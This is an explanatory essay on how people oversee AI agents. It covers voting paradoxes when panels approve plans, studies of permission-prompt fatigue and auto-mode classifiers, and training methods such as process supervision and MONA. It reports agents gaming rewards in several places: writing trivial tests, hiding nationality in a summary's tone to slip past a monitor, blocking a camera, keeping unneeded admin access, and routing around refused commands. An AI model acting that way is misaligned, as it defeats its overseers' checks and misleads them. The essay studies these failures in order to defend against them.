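Hagedorn's main objection doesn't apply to her, because she is entitled to write her own plan. But she may not realise she has written one, and neither she nor the agent may have considered what it will do. Testing whether the edited command still runs would not help much, just as the court's test of workability did not stop the 402-year rule. It would be safer to let her strike only whole actions. If she wants to edit within an action, the agent should explain what the new version would do and wait for her to confirm.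 Similarly, some presidents cannot enact the remainder of a bill on their own.

### When several people vote on the parts

Dependence causes more trouble when a group decides, because its members may have different combinations in mind. Lacy and Niou (2000) examined this in *A Problem with Referendums*. A voter has non-separable preferences if what she wants on one question depends on the result of another. A ballot that asks about each question separately gives her no way to express that dependence.

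Suppose a town with three voters holds referendums on a library, a swimming pool and an ice rink. It can afford any two, but building all three would bankrupt it, which every voter considers the worst outcome. The first voter wants the library and the pool, the second the library and the rink, and the third the pool and the rink. If each votes for the two projects she wants, all three pass by two votes to one, and the town goes bankrupt. Lacy and Niou showed that separate votes can produce an outcome that everyone ranks last.

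The town would avoid bankruptcy if it voted on the projects one at a time and announced each result before the next vote. Once the town has approved two projects, all three voters will oppose the third. But the order of the votes then determines which project fails, because the last one will be rejected. If an agent chose the order in which a panel reviewed its steps, it could influence which steps the panel approved.

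Even when preferences are separable, separate votes can produce a combination that nobody voted for. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker (1998) called this *The Paradox of Multiple Elections*. In one of their examples, 13 people vote on three proposals. One person supports all three, three people each support a different pair, and the other nine support only one proposal, with three people for each. Every proposal gets six votes in favour and seven against, so all three fail, although nobody voted against all three.

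In one California election, no voter in the data studied was on the winning side of every proposition on a long ballot. With 28 propositions, for example, there are about 268 million possible combinations of results, so the winning one may easily have no supporters. It could still be a good outcome, but if its parts depend on one another, nobody may have thought about how they work together.

A panel that votes separately on each part of the database plan could delete the only records, even if every reviewer votes for a safe combination. Suppose the deletion is safe if either a backup or a cloud copy exists. The first reviewer approves the backup and the deletion, the second approves the cloud copy and the deletion, and the third rejects all three parts. The deletion passes by two votes to one, while the backup and the cloud copy each fail by the same margin, so the panel deletes the records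 without keeping a copy.

When each part of a plan has a fixed list of prerequisites, a majority can't approve a part without them. For example, if the deletion always needs the cloud copy, any reviewer who approves a valid set that includes the deletion also approves the copy, so the copy gets at least as many votes. A majority can approve an invalid combination when reviewers can satisfy the same requirement in different ways, so the software should check the combined result as well as each person's answers.

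A panel can also approve a harmful plan when no step depends on any other. Suppose three overseers vote on three steps, and each likes two and strongly dislikes the other.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Overseer B | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Overseer C | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

Every item passes by two votes to one, but all three overseers would reject the whole plan. This happens because a majority vote counts a gain of 1 and a loss of 3 equally. It doesn't result from dependence between the items, since the overseers' preferences are separable. Separable preferences do prevent the approved plan from being everyone's last choice, the worst result in the town example, because at least two overseers prefer the approved plan to the same plan without item 1.

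Judging each step in light of the earlier ones protects a single approver, but it doesn't protect this panel. Item 1 passes because B and C gain compared with doing nothing, although A loses. Adding item 2 then helps A and C, and adding item 3 helps A and B, so those pass too. But after the third vote, everyone is worse off than at the start.

If the panel held a final vote on the items that passed separately, it would unanimously reject this plan. Letting any overseer strike an item would also protect the panel, because each item has one opponent. But that rule would block many useful plans, such as the earlier logroll in which three voters each accepted two unwanted projects in exchange for a favourite.

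A final vote wouldn't save a plan like that either, because the separate votes would already have removed all its items, so the panel would also need to vote on the original plan. Even if the panel unanimously rejected the plan in the table, two of the three overseers would still prefer item 1 alone to doing nothing. An agent could restart the same cycle by repeatedly proposing new combinations, so the panel also needs a rule about when a rejected plan may come back.

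## How carefully people review plans and single actions

A veto protects an approver only if she notices what she ought to refuse. In the bargaining models, she reads every item and knows what it is worth to her. In the database example, refusing the deletion raises the plan's value to the manager from 7 to 11. If the agent asks her about each step and she notices the deletion with probability c, her average payoff is 7 + 4c. Suppose she instead reviews the whole plan and notices the deletion with probability d. When she notices it, she can send the plan back and a cooperative agent will remove the step, so her average payoff is 7 + 4d. Leaving aside the time each kind of review takes, she should choose the one that makes her more likely to notice the deletion.

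Both numbers have to be measured rather than derived from theory, because they depend on how people behave when an agent interrupts them. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Approval rates for prompts and plans

In August 2026 Anthropic began to make auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with data on how people used manual approval. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented.

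Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click without reading. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in the year, reported an approval rate of 93 percent and attributed it to approval fatigue.

You can't tell from an approval rate alone how carefully people review requests, because the rate also depends on how many requests deserve a refusal. Let p be the share of requests that a user should refuse, c the chance that she refuses one of these, and f the chance that she refuses a harmless one. She then refuses a share pc + (1 − p)f of all requests. If 3 requests in 100 are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses 3 percent. If only 1 in 100 is bad, a poor reviewer who catches 14 percent of bad requests and refuses 2.9 percent of harmless ones for other reasons also refuses about 3 percent. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

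The 39 percent is just as hard to interpret. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different software library or want a smaller change, without having found any danger. Telling the agent to keep planning may well count as a rejection too. Plan mode is also optional, so many people who see a plan asked for one.

The two figures also measure different things, since a plan can cover a whole task and a prompt covers one command. Suppose a task triggers 16 prompts and the user independently has a 3 percent chance of refusing each one. The chance that she refuses at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39 percent. A programming job can trigger dozens of prompts, so people may object to a similar share of tasks whether they review whole plans or single commands. Refusals probably cluster in a few troublesome tasks, which would make the share of tasks with a refused prompt lower than this calculation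 suggests.

People's settings are clearer evidence that they don't want to review every command. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Five percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

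The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that sessions now start in auto mode on every subscription. Approval rates will therefore mostly come from people who chose to answer prompts themselves, and who may be more careful than the users of early 2026.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic also measured c more directly in an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

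Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The classifier (the model that reviews actions in auto mode) blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures for the cases where the testers and the classifier disagreed are enough to complete the comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
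| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. In the database example, a manager as inattentive as these testers would average about 7.5 with item-by-item approval, compared with 7 if she accepted the whole plan.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance didn't change. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not explain how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command. If they didn't choose at random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

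Even early in the session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue can't be the main reason they did. Cutting the number of prompts might bring tired reviewers back to rejecting it 17 percent of the time, but a designer would need to change something else to raise that rate much further.

The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own code and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual. Anthropic was also defending a product change when it published the results. Most importantly for the choice between the two rules, no group of testers reviewed plans, so the experiment measured c but not d.

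Anthropic's data from real work point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

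### When the danger depends on what the user meant

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but many of an agent's mistakes look like ordinary work. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computing cluster, where jobs with similar names belong to other tickets or other people. A command that cancels the wrong job looks just like the correct command unless the reviewer knows which job the user meant.

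Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests. Some named a target exactly, while others left the agent to work out which jobs, files, services or versions of the code the user meant. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of them on targets it had no permission to touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81 percent.

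Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check, on the grounds that programmers can review and undo such edits later. But in this test, some of those files controlled the jobs and stored items. The classifier might block a command to cancel the wrong job, but the agent could get the same result by deleting the job's entry from a file. Of the 91 harmful actions that the classifier did examine, it missed 64, or 70 percent. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it examined.

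Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so these numbers don't contradict Anthropic's 89 percent. They tested a single model in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings. But the results suggest an automated reviewer is much better at detecting a destructive command than at determining whether the user wanted it.

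Anthropic had found a similar weakness in its own tests, where the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as approved by the user. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, which did not clearly permit it to overwrite the project's shared history.

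People should have an advantage here, since they know what they meant. Ji and colleagues' study didn't include a group of human reviewers, so it can't show whether people use this knowledge when a prompt appears. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It conceded in its earlier post that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, though the experiment with testers suggests that few people do.

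### Refusing an assistant that does too much

People did considerably better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, and included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

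One group in Yan's study approved or refused every action. They blocked 60 percent of the seven unrequested actions and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones. Their blocking rate was more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Several differences could explain the gap. The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, including any cost or recipient, while the testers had to interpret a command. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions. More than a third of the requests they saw were unnecessary, which gave them good reason to stay alert, while the testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones.

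Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, even if the participant was happy to have it done. When people decided on each action separately, 88 percent allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would consider helpful. Excluding that call lowers the share of unrequested actions they approved from 40 percent to 32 percent.

In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. People in this group approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the people who had reviewed everything. Seeing fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions, which suggests that the number of prompts was not the main problem.

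A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67 percent of the time. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected, although Yan did not test that explanation. The comparison with the other groups is less reliable than a fully randomized one, because Yan recruited extra participants for this group alone, and people in it saw prompts only for actions their own rules had left undecided.

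Both groups with fewer prompts did worse than the group that answered all eighteen, so asking people fewer questions doesn't necessarily improve their answers. But we can't conclude much about fatigue over a working day from only eighteen prompts.

### Reviewing the plan, the steps or both

The closest thing to a direct comparison of plan review and step review is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an experiment with 248 people. Participants used a simulated assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Some could edit the plan before the assistant started. Some could check each action, and then accept it, ask for a different one or specify their own. Others could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight.

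The table gives the average quality of the final plans, the share of correct results across all six tasks, and the results for three tasks in which control made a clear difference.

| What participants controlled | Plan quality (out of 5) | All six tasks | Currency exchange | Alarm | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| The steps | 3.8 | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
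| The plan | 3.6 | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| The plan and the steps | 3.7 | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Across all six tasks combined, the differences in correct results were too small to distinguish from chance. The individual tasks are more informative because the assistant made its errors at different stages.

For the currency exchange, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars in two transactions. The assistant put both into one step of its plan, but it could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped one. Checking the steps couldn't fix this, because the missing transaction never came up for approval. Editing the plan could fix it, but only about one person in eight or ten got the right result.

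The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the user's request. Only people who reviewed that action could change it. They got the right result about 22 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for people who didn't review it.

The assistant's plan for the alarm was already perfect, but some participants made it worse by editing it. Editing also lowered the quality of the other two perfect plans, for the flight and the trip. An overseer who rejects or rewrites a good plan can do as much damage as one who approves a bad plan, and Anthropic's 39 percent figure can't be used to tell the two apart.

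Participants were poor at judging which plans to trust. On each of the three tasks where the assistant's plan was flawed, between 79 and 97 percent of those who had to use it unchanged trusted it to produce the right outcome. Gaole He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. Letting people edit the plan or check the steps did not make their trust more accurate, and both added to their mental workload and lowered their confidence.

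The assistant had a perfect plan in 717 cases, but the result was still wrong in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In almost all the others, it failed to produce a usable action. Assistants with the lowest-quality plans, which had serious flaws, succeeded only 1.8 percent of the time.

The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations behind current agents, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of today's systems. Better models should make fewer mistakes of both kinds, so reviewers would encounter errors less often. The experiment also included no planted dangerous actions, and participants could rewrite plans and actions as well as refuse them. The study is therefore better evidence of which errors people can correct at each stage than of how often a veto would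 stop something harmful.

### Why a reasonable plan can hide a wrong answer

Later work with stronger models suggests why people trust plans so easily. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser. It lets users edit its plan, asks for approval before irreversible actions, and shows a record of its steps.

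In the first study, these controls still let many errors through. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. The plan to compare two prices was sensible, so reviewing it would not have revealed the problem.

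In the second study, participants saw finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They recognised wrong answers only 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process, compared with 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the exact gap means little. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or resembled what they would have done.

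An overseer who approves a plan makes much the same judgement. She can see that the steps make sense, but not yet whether the agent will carry them out properly. If she remembers the plan as sound, she may also check the result less carefully, although the study did not test that.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the original display. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77 percent compared with 73 percent. But when participants mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are rough. Still, the increase in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge a review screen by how fast or how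 confident it makes people.

Several participants also found it hard to judge a piece of evidence when they looked only at single steps, because they didn't know where it fitted in the agent's work. People who answer prompts without having seen a plan face the same difficulty.

### What programmers say, and what a refusal covers

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's experiment suggests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these 107, who could choose more than one answer, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

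People may exaggerate how carefully they review requests, but they may also take more care when a request seems important. About 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible if dangerous requests look unusual, but it gives little protection against the actions that Ji and colleagues studied, where a routine command has the wrong target.

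More than two thirds of those surveyed interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked, and about half checked the result at the end. Forty percent sometimes let it run with little monitoring. People who rarely refuse prompts may therefore be planning to correct mistakes later, which works only when they can undo the damage.

One interviewee had refused several requests from an agent while debugging a program. The agent eventually stopped asking and switched to another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was consistent with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should let people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

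This distinction makes the analogy with the item veto imperfect. When a governor strikes a road project, the legislature can't use another sentence in the same bill to build the road. But if the manager refuses a command to delete the old database, the agent might empty its tables with another command, because the software recorded only her refusal of the first command and not her intention to protect the records. When she sends back a plan, she has a natural opportunity to explain her objection, and her explanation can apply to all the agent's later actions.

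Agents need some freedom to look for alternatives, because otherwise a refusal would end many useful tasks. In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent is told the reason and instructed to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limit catches an agent that keeps being refused, but not one whose first alternative gets past the reviewer.

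### Which errors each kind of review can catch

Step-by-step approval cannot reveal an omission, because an agent never asks for permission not to do something. If the agent left a backup out of its plan to move the database, the manager could read every prompt without seeing the problem. A list of all the steps gives her a chance to notice that the backup is missing. Similarly, only the people who could edit the plan were able to restore the missing currency transaction. Seeing the whole plan also makes it easier to spot a misunderstood goal or two steps that are harmful together.

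Reviewing a plan can't catch an error that the agent makes only when carrying out the plan. "Delete the old database" is a reasonable step if the user has agreed to it, but the agent may later type the name of the new one. A user who reviews each action could catch that mistake in the command if she read closely and remembered which name was which. She can also refuse an action that was never in the plan. An automated reviewer seems much more reliable than a person at stopping obviously destructive commands, especially late in a long session, but much less reliable when an ordinary command is dangerous because it has the wrong target.

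Checking the finished work can reveal mistakes that weren't visible in the plan or the prompts. But it can't reverse a deletion if there is no backup, and the aquarium task shows how easily people accept a plausible result.

These differences affect what a reviewer could notice, but she may miss some of it. Estimates of c range from 5 percent for tired testers facing a single dangerous command to 60 percent for people supervising a short series of everyday actions. None of these studies measured d for the same dangers. He and colleagues varied control over plans and steps separately but planted no dangerous actions, while Anthropic planted dangerous commands but showed them only in prompts.

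To compare the two rules, researchers would need to randomly assign people to review a plan, individual prompts or both, and give every group the same tasks. They could plant omissions, unwanted steps, harmful combinations and commands with the wrong target, and vary when each one appeared. A trial with 1,053 testers could be large enough. If half reviewed plans and half reviewed prompts, and 13.6 percent of the prompt group caught the danger, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of six or seven percentage points. They would also have to count how many good plans and harmless actions people refused, because a reviewer could catch every danger by rejecting everything, but no work would get done.

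## Approval as a training signal: rewarding steps or outcomes

A person's approval can shape an agent during training, before anyone gives it a real task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many practice tasks, and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the reward, may come from a person, an automatic test or another model that predicts people's ratings. Whoever sets the reward has to decide how much of the work each score covers, just as the manager decides how much each approval covers. If she scores only whole plans, training improves the plans overall but may also reinforce parts she would have refused.

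### How training can produce a bundle

Suppose a reviewer adds one point for every useful step in a plan, subtracts half a point for every harmful one, and reports only the total. If a model produces one plan with four useful steps and one harmful step, it scores 3.5. If it produces another with three useful steps and no harmful ones, that plan scores 3.

Common training methods compare each score with the average, which is 3.25 here. The five-step plan scored above average, so the software makes all five steps more likely, including the harmful one. If the reviewer had scored each step, the software could have discouraged the harmful step and kept the other four.

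In Fox and Polborn's model, a proposer ties items together because it knows what the approver will accept. The AI in this example doesn't need to know anything about the reviewer or want to include the harmful step.

More training may solve the problem. If the model also tries the four useful steps alone, that plan scores 4, and training shifts the model towards it. But the model may rarely leave the harmful step out. The reviewer may also give only a yes or no. If the plans worth 3.5 and 4 both get a yes, training doesn't favor the better one.

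When a harmful step helps the plan succeed, longer training makes the problem worse. Suppose that keeping administrator access raises the agent's chance of completing a database move from 85 to 95 percent. The move is worth 10 to the manager and the harm from the access is 2, so her average outcome is 8.5 without the access and 7.5 with it. But if she rewards successful moves and doesn't notice the access, plans that include it receive an average reward of 9.5, compared with 8.5 for plans that don't. Longer training will then make the agent more likely to keep its access.

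### Evidence from mathematics

Outcome supervision scores only a model's final result, while process supervision scores each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school arithmetic in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained one model to imitate full solutions written by people, and another only on whether its final answers were right.

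The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3 percent of the time for the first and 23.5 percent for the second. But among solutions with the right answer, 11.4 percent of the first model's and 19.8 percent of the second's contained a mistake in the reasoning. The people who checked the reasoning often disagreed, and depending on whose judgement one accepts, these reasoning error rates could be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent for the first model and from 8 to 32 percent for the second.

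In one math problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers correctly gave 12, after stating that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". Outcome supervision fully rewards this solution because the final answer is correct.

But a model trained on outcomes can sometimes score steps well. Uesato and colleagues trained a separate model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time, and with the outcomes only 77 percent of the time. Using its scores as the reward cut the rate of mistaken reasoning to 5.5 percent, compared with 12.4 percent when the reward depended only on the final answer.

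They warned that this may not work outside mathematics. A wrong step in mathematics seldom leads to the right answer, but in other work bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings. The administrator access in the database example is a similar case.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps as right, wrong or neutral, and the researchers used the labels to train a model to judge solutions. When the model chose among many attempted solutions to each test problem, it picked a correct one 78.2 percent of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a model trained on final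 answers.

Safety methods often make a model perform worse, a loss known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues described their result as a negative alignment tax because the method they considered safer also performed better. They showed that step labels produce better judges, but they did not use either judge to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result therefore leaves open how a model would behave if it learned to score well with such a judge. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) raises the question of whether the benefits extend to fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut.

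### Why scoring each step is not enough

Even when every step has its own score, ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the scores that follow it. If the scores are r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T, training adjusts step i to increase

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T.

A model learns to plan when its early steps earn credit for later results. Making a backup, for example, achieves nothing at the time, but it earns credit if it later saves the task. Unfortunately, an early step can also earn credit by making later steps easier to score well on.

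Suppose the agent first writes a check that the old and new databases match, and then copies the records. The manager gives 0.9 to a thorough check and 0.7 to a quick one that only counts the records. The copy's score depends on how well it passes the check the agent wrote. Early in training, the agent's copies contain errors that only the thorough check catches, so they average 0.6 on the thorough check and 1.0 on the quick one.

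| | Score for the check | Score for the copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough check | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Quick check | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training favours the quick check, although the manager gave it the lower score. It also stops improving the copying, because a faulty copy already receives the maximum score.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent takes a step, and an overseer scores both its immediate result and how useful she expects it to be for the rest of the task. Training then adjusts that step using only this score:

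rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the overseer's approval, her forecast of the step's later usefulness. The scores of later steps don't flow back to it.

In the example, MONA pushes the agent towards the thorough check, which scores 0.9 against the quick check's 0.7. The agent can then raise its second score only by learning to copy the records properly. If the manager had scored the two checks equally, MONA would not have pushed the agent towards either, whereas ordinary training would still have pushed it towards the quick one.

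The method is short-sighted in how it assigns credit, but the agent can still learn long plans. For example, it learns to make backups because the overseer can see why they will be useful. But it has no incentive to learn an early step whose only advantage is a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

The idea of guiding an agent by approval of its actions goes back to 2014, when Paul Christiano proposed it in *Approval directed agents*. He describes an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to be relatively harmless. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do mediocre work, whereas an agent pursuing a badly specified goal might have reason to hide the problem from its overseer.

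### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built three tasks in which an agent could earn more by cheating over several steps. In each task, they used the same scores for ordinary training and MONA, so MONA had no extra information about the cheating.

| Task | Intended behaviour | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Varied tests and a working program | Trivial tests and a program that passes only those | More varied tests and better programs |
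| Summarise a loan application, then decide on it | Leave out nationality and ignore it | Hints at nationality through the tone of the summary | Neutral summaries and decisions that ignore nationality |
| Push a box into a hole watched by a camera | Push in one box | Blocks the camera and pushes in two | Pushes in one box |

In the programming task, another model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent had learned to exploit this. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less reward during training, but did better on separate tests that the agents could not influence.

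In the loan task, the agent had to summarize each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the agent described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

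A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality, but it almost never found one. An overseer who approved the summary and the decision separately would also have missed the discrimination, because neither looked discriminatory on its own. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect earlier safety training had made the agent reluctant to mention nationality openly, so it found the hidden method first.

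The third task took place on a small grid, where Farquhar and colleagues could study longer sequences of steps. Using their released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network cheated 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training. After MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA made it stop.

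These tasks show that the mechanism works, but not how often agents would learn such tricks in practice. The researchers designed them to reward cheating, and the two language tasks had only two steps. In the programming task, they also told the model to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. For instance, a program could contain a list of the expected test answers, and a careless judge might give it full marks. The agent also has an incentive to make a step sound more useful than it is, since the overseer's opinion is part of its reward.

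### Step rewards derived from outcomes

MONA depends on the overseer scoring a step before she knows how the task turned out. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a second model, which they did not train further, and based approval on whether that model decided correctly. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the cheating returned. A manager who waits to see whether the move succeeds before scoring each step could recreate this problem.

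Much recent research on agents derives step rewards from outcomes to help agents learn faster. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the agent gets a reward only at the end. An agent that fails after fifty steps then has little indication of where it went wrong.

Researchers have found several ways to divide the final reward among steps. *SALT* (2025) gets feedback on steps from a graph of the agent's attempts, without extra labels or another model. *AttnSR* (2026) traces which earlier steps the model attended to at the end and makes their rewards depend on how well the whole attempt did. *T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses past attempts to estimate how much closer each step brings the agent to success. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains a model on comparisons between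 whole attempts and uses it to score individual actions. Its agents needed less practice and completed tasks in fewer steps than agents trained on outcomes alone.

These methods should help with the harmful step that just happened to be part of a good plan, since better credit assignment can separate it from the useful steps. They are unlikely to help with the administrator access, because it makes success more likely and a method that measures each step's contribution to success would reward it more precisely. This is an inference from how the methods work, since the papers measure performance rather than unwanted steps.

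Developers can also score a step more directly. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) trains an agent that takes notes while reading long documents. It rewards the final answer, and also rewards each update to the notes for adding information relevant to the known answer. This requires someone to know the answer in advance. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it isn't clear for most agent actions whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from what happens later. The paper instead uses software to check steps against a formal specification, which works for properties that someone can specify.

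*VeriGate* (2026) warns that agents trained on scores from a model that judges steps can learn to exploit that model's errors without reasoning any better. People's answers to permission prompts could be an even worse reward. Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands they saw, so training on their answers would usually reward an agent for proposing one.

### Plans that the overseer can't foresee

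The main objection to MONA is that an agent will learn only plans whose value its overseer can recognise in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned this move, because an expert would have given it a low score in advance. Christiano described the same limit for Arthur, who can act on an idea only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh.

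The limit is less strict than it sounds because people can often judge steps they couldn't have thought of themselves. The manager may not be able to write a migration script, but she can see why a backup is useful. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can improve on an expert. Suppose the overseer accurately scores each action by how well the task would go if the expert took over afterwards. The agent then does at least as well as the expert, because it can choose a better action than the expert's at every step. The proof measures success by the task's ordinary reward, and a real overseer's forecasts would be less accurate.

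Christiano suggested making the overseer, Hugh, more capable. Hugh could spend far longer on a rating than a live decision would allow, use assistants and computers, or rate smaller choices. In chess, he might rate which lines of play the agent, Arthur, should examine instead of the final move. An earlier approved agent could also help him judge its more capable successor.

Giving the manager stronger help can bring back the original problem. If she asks a prediction market how useful a step will be, traders may realise that it sets up a trick and correctly predict a high final reward. She would then approve the step without knowing about the trick. Letting the agent explain its step could help her understand an unfamiliar idea, but would also give it more opportunity to persuade her of a bad one.

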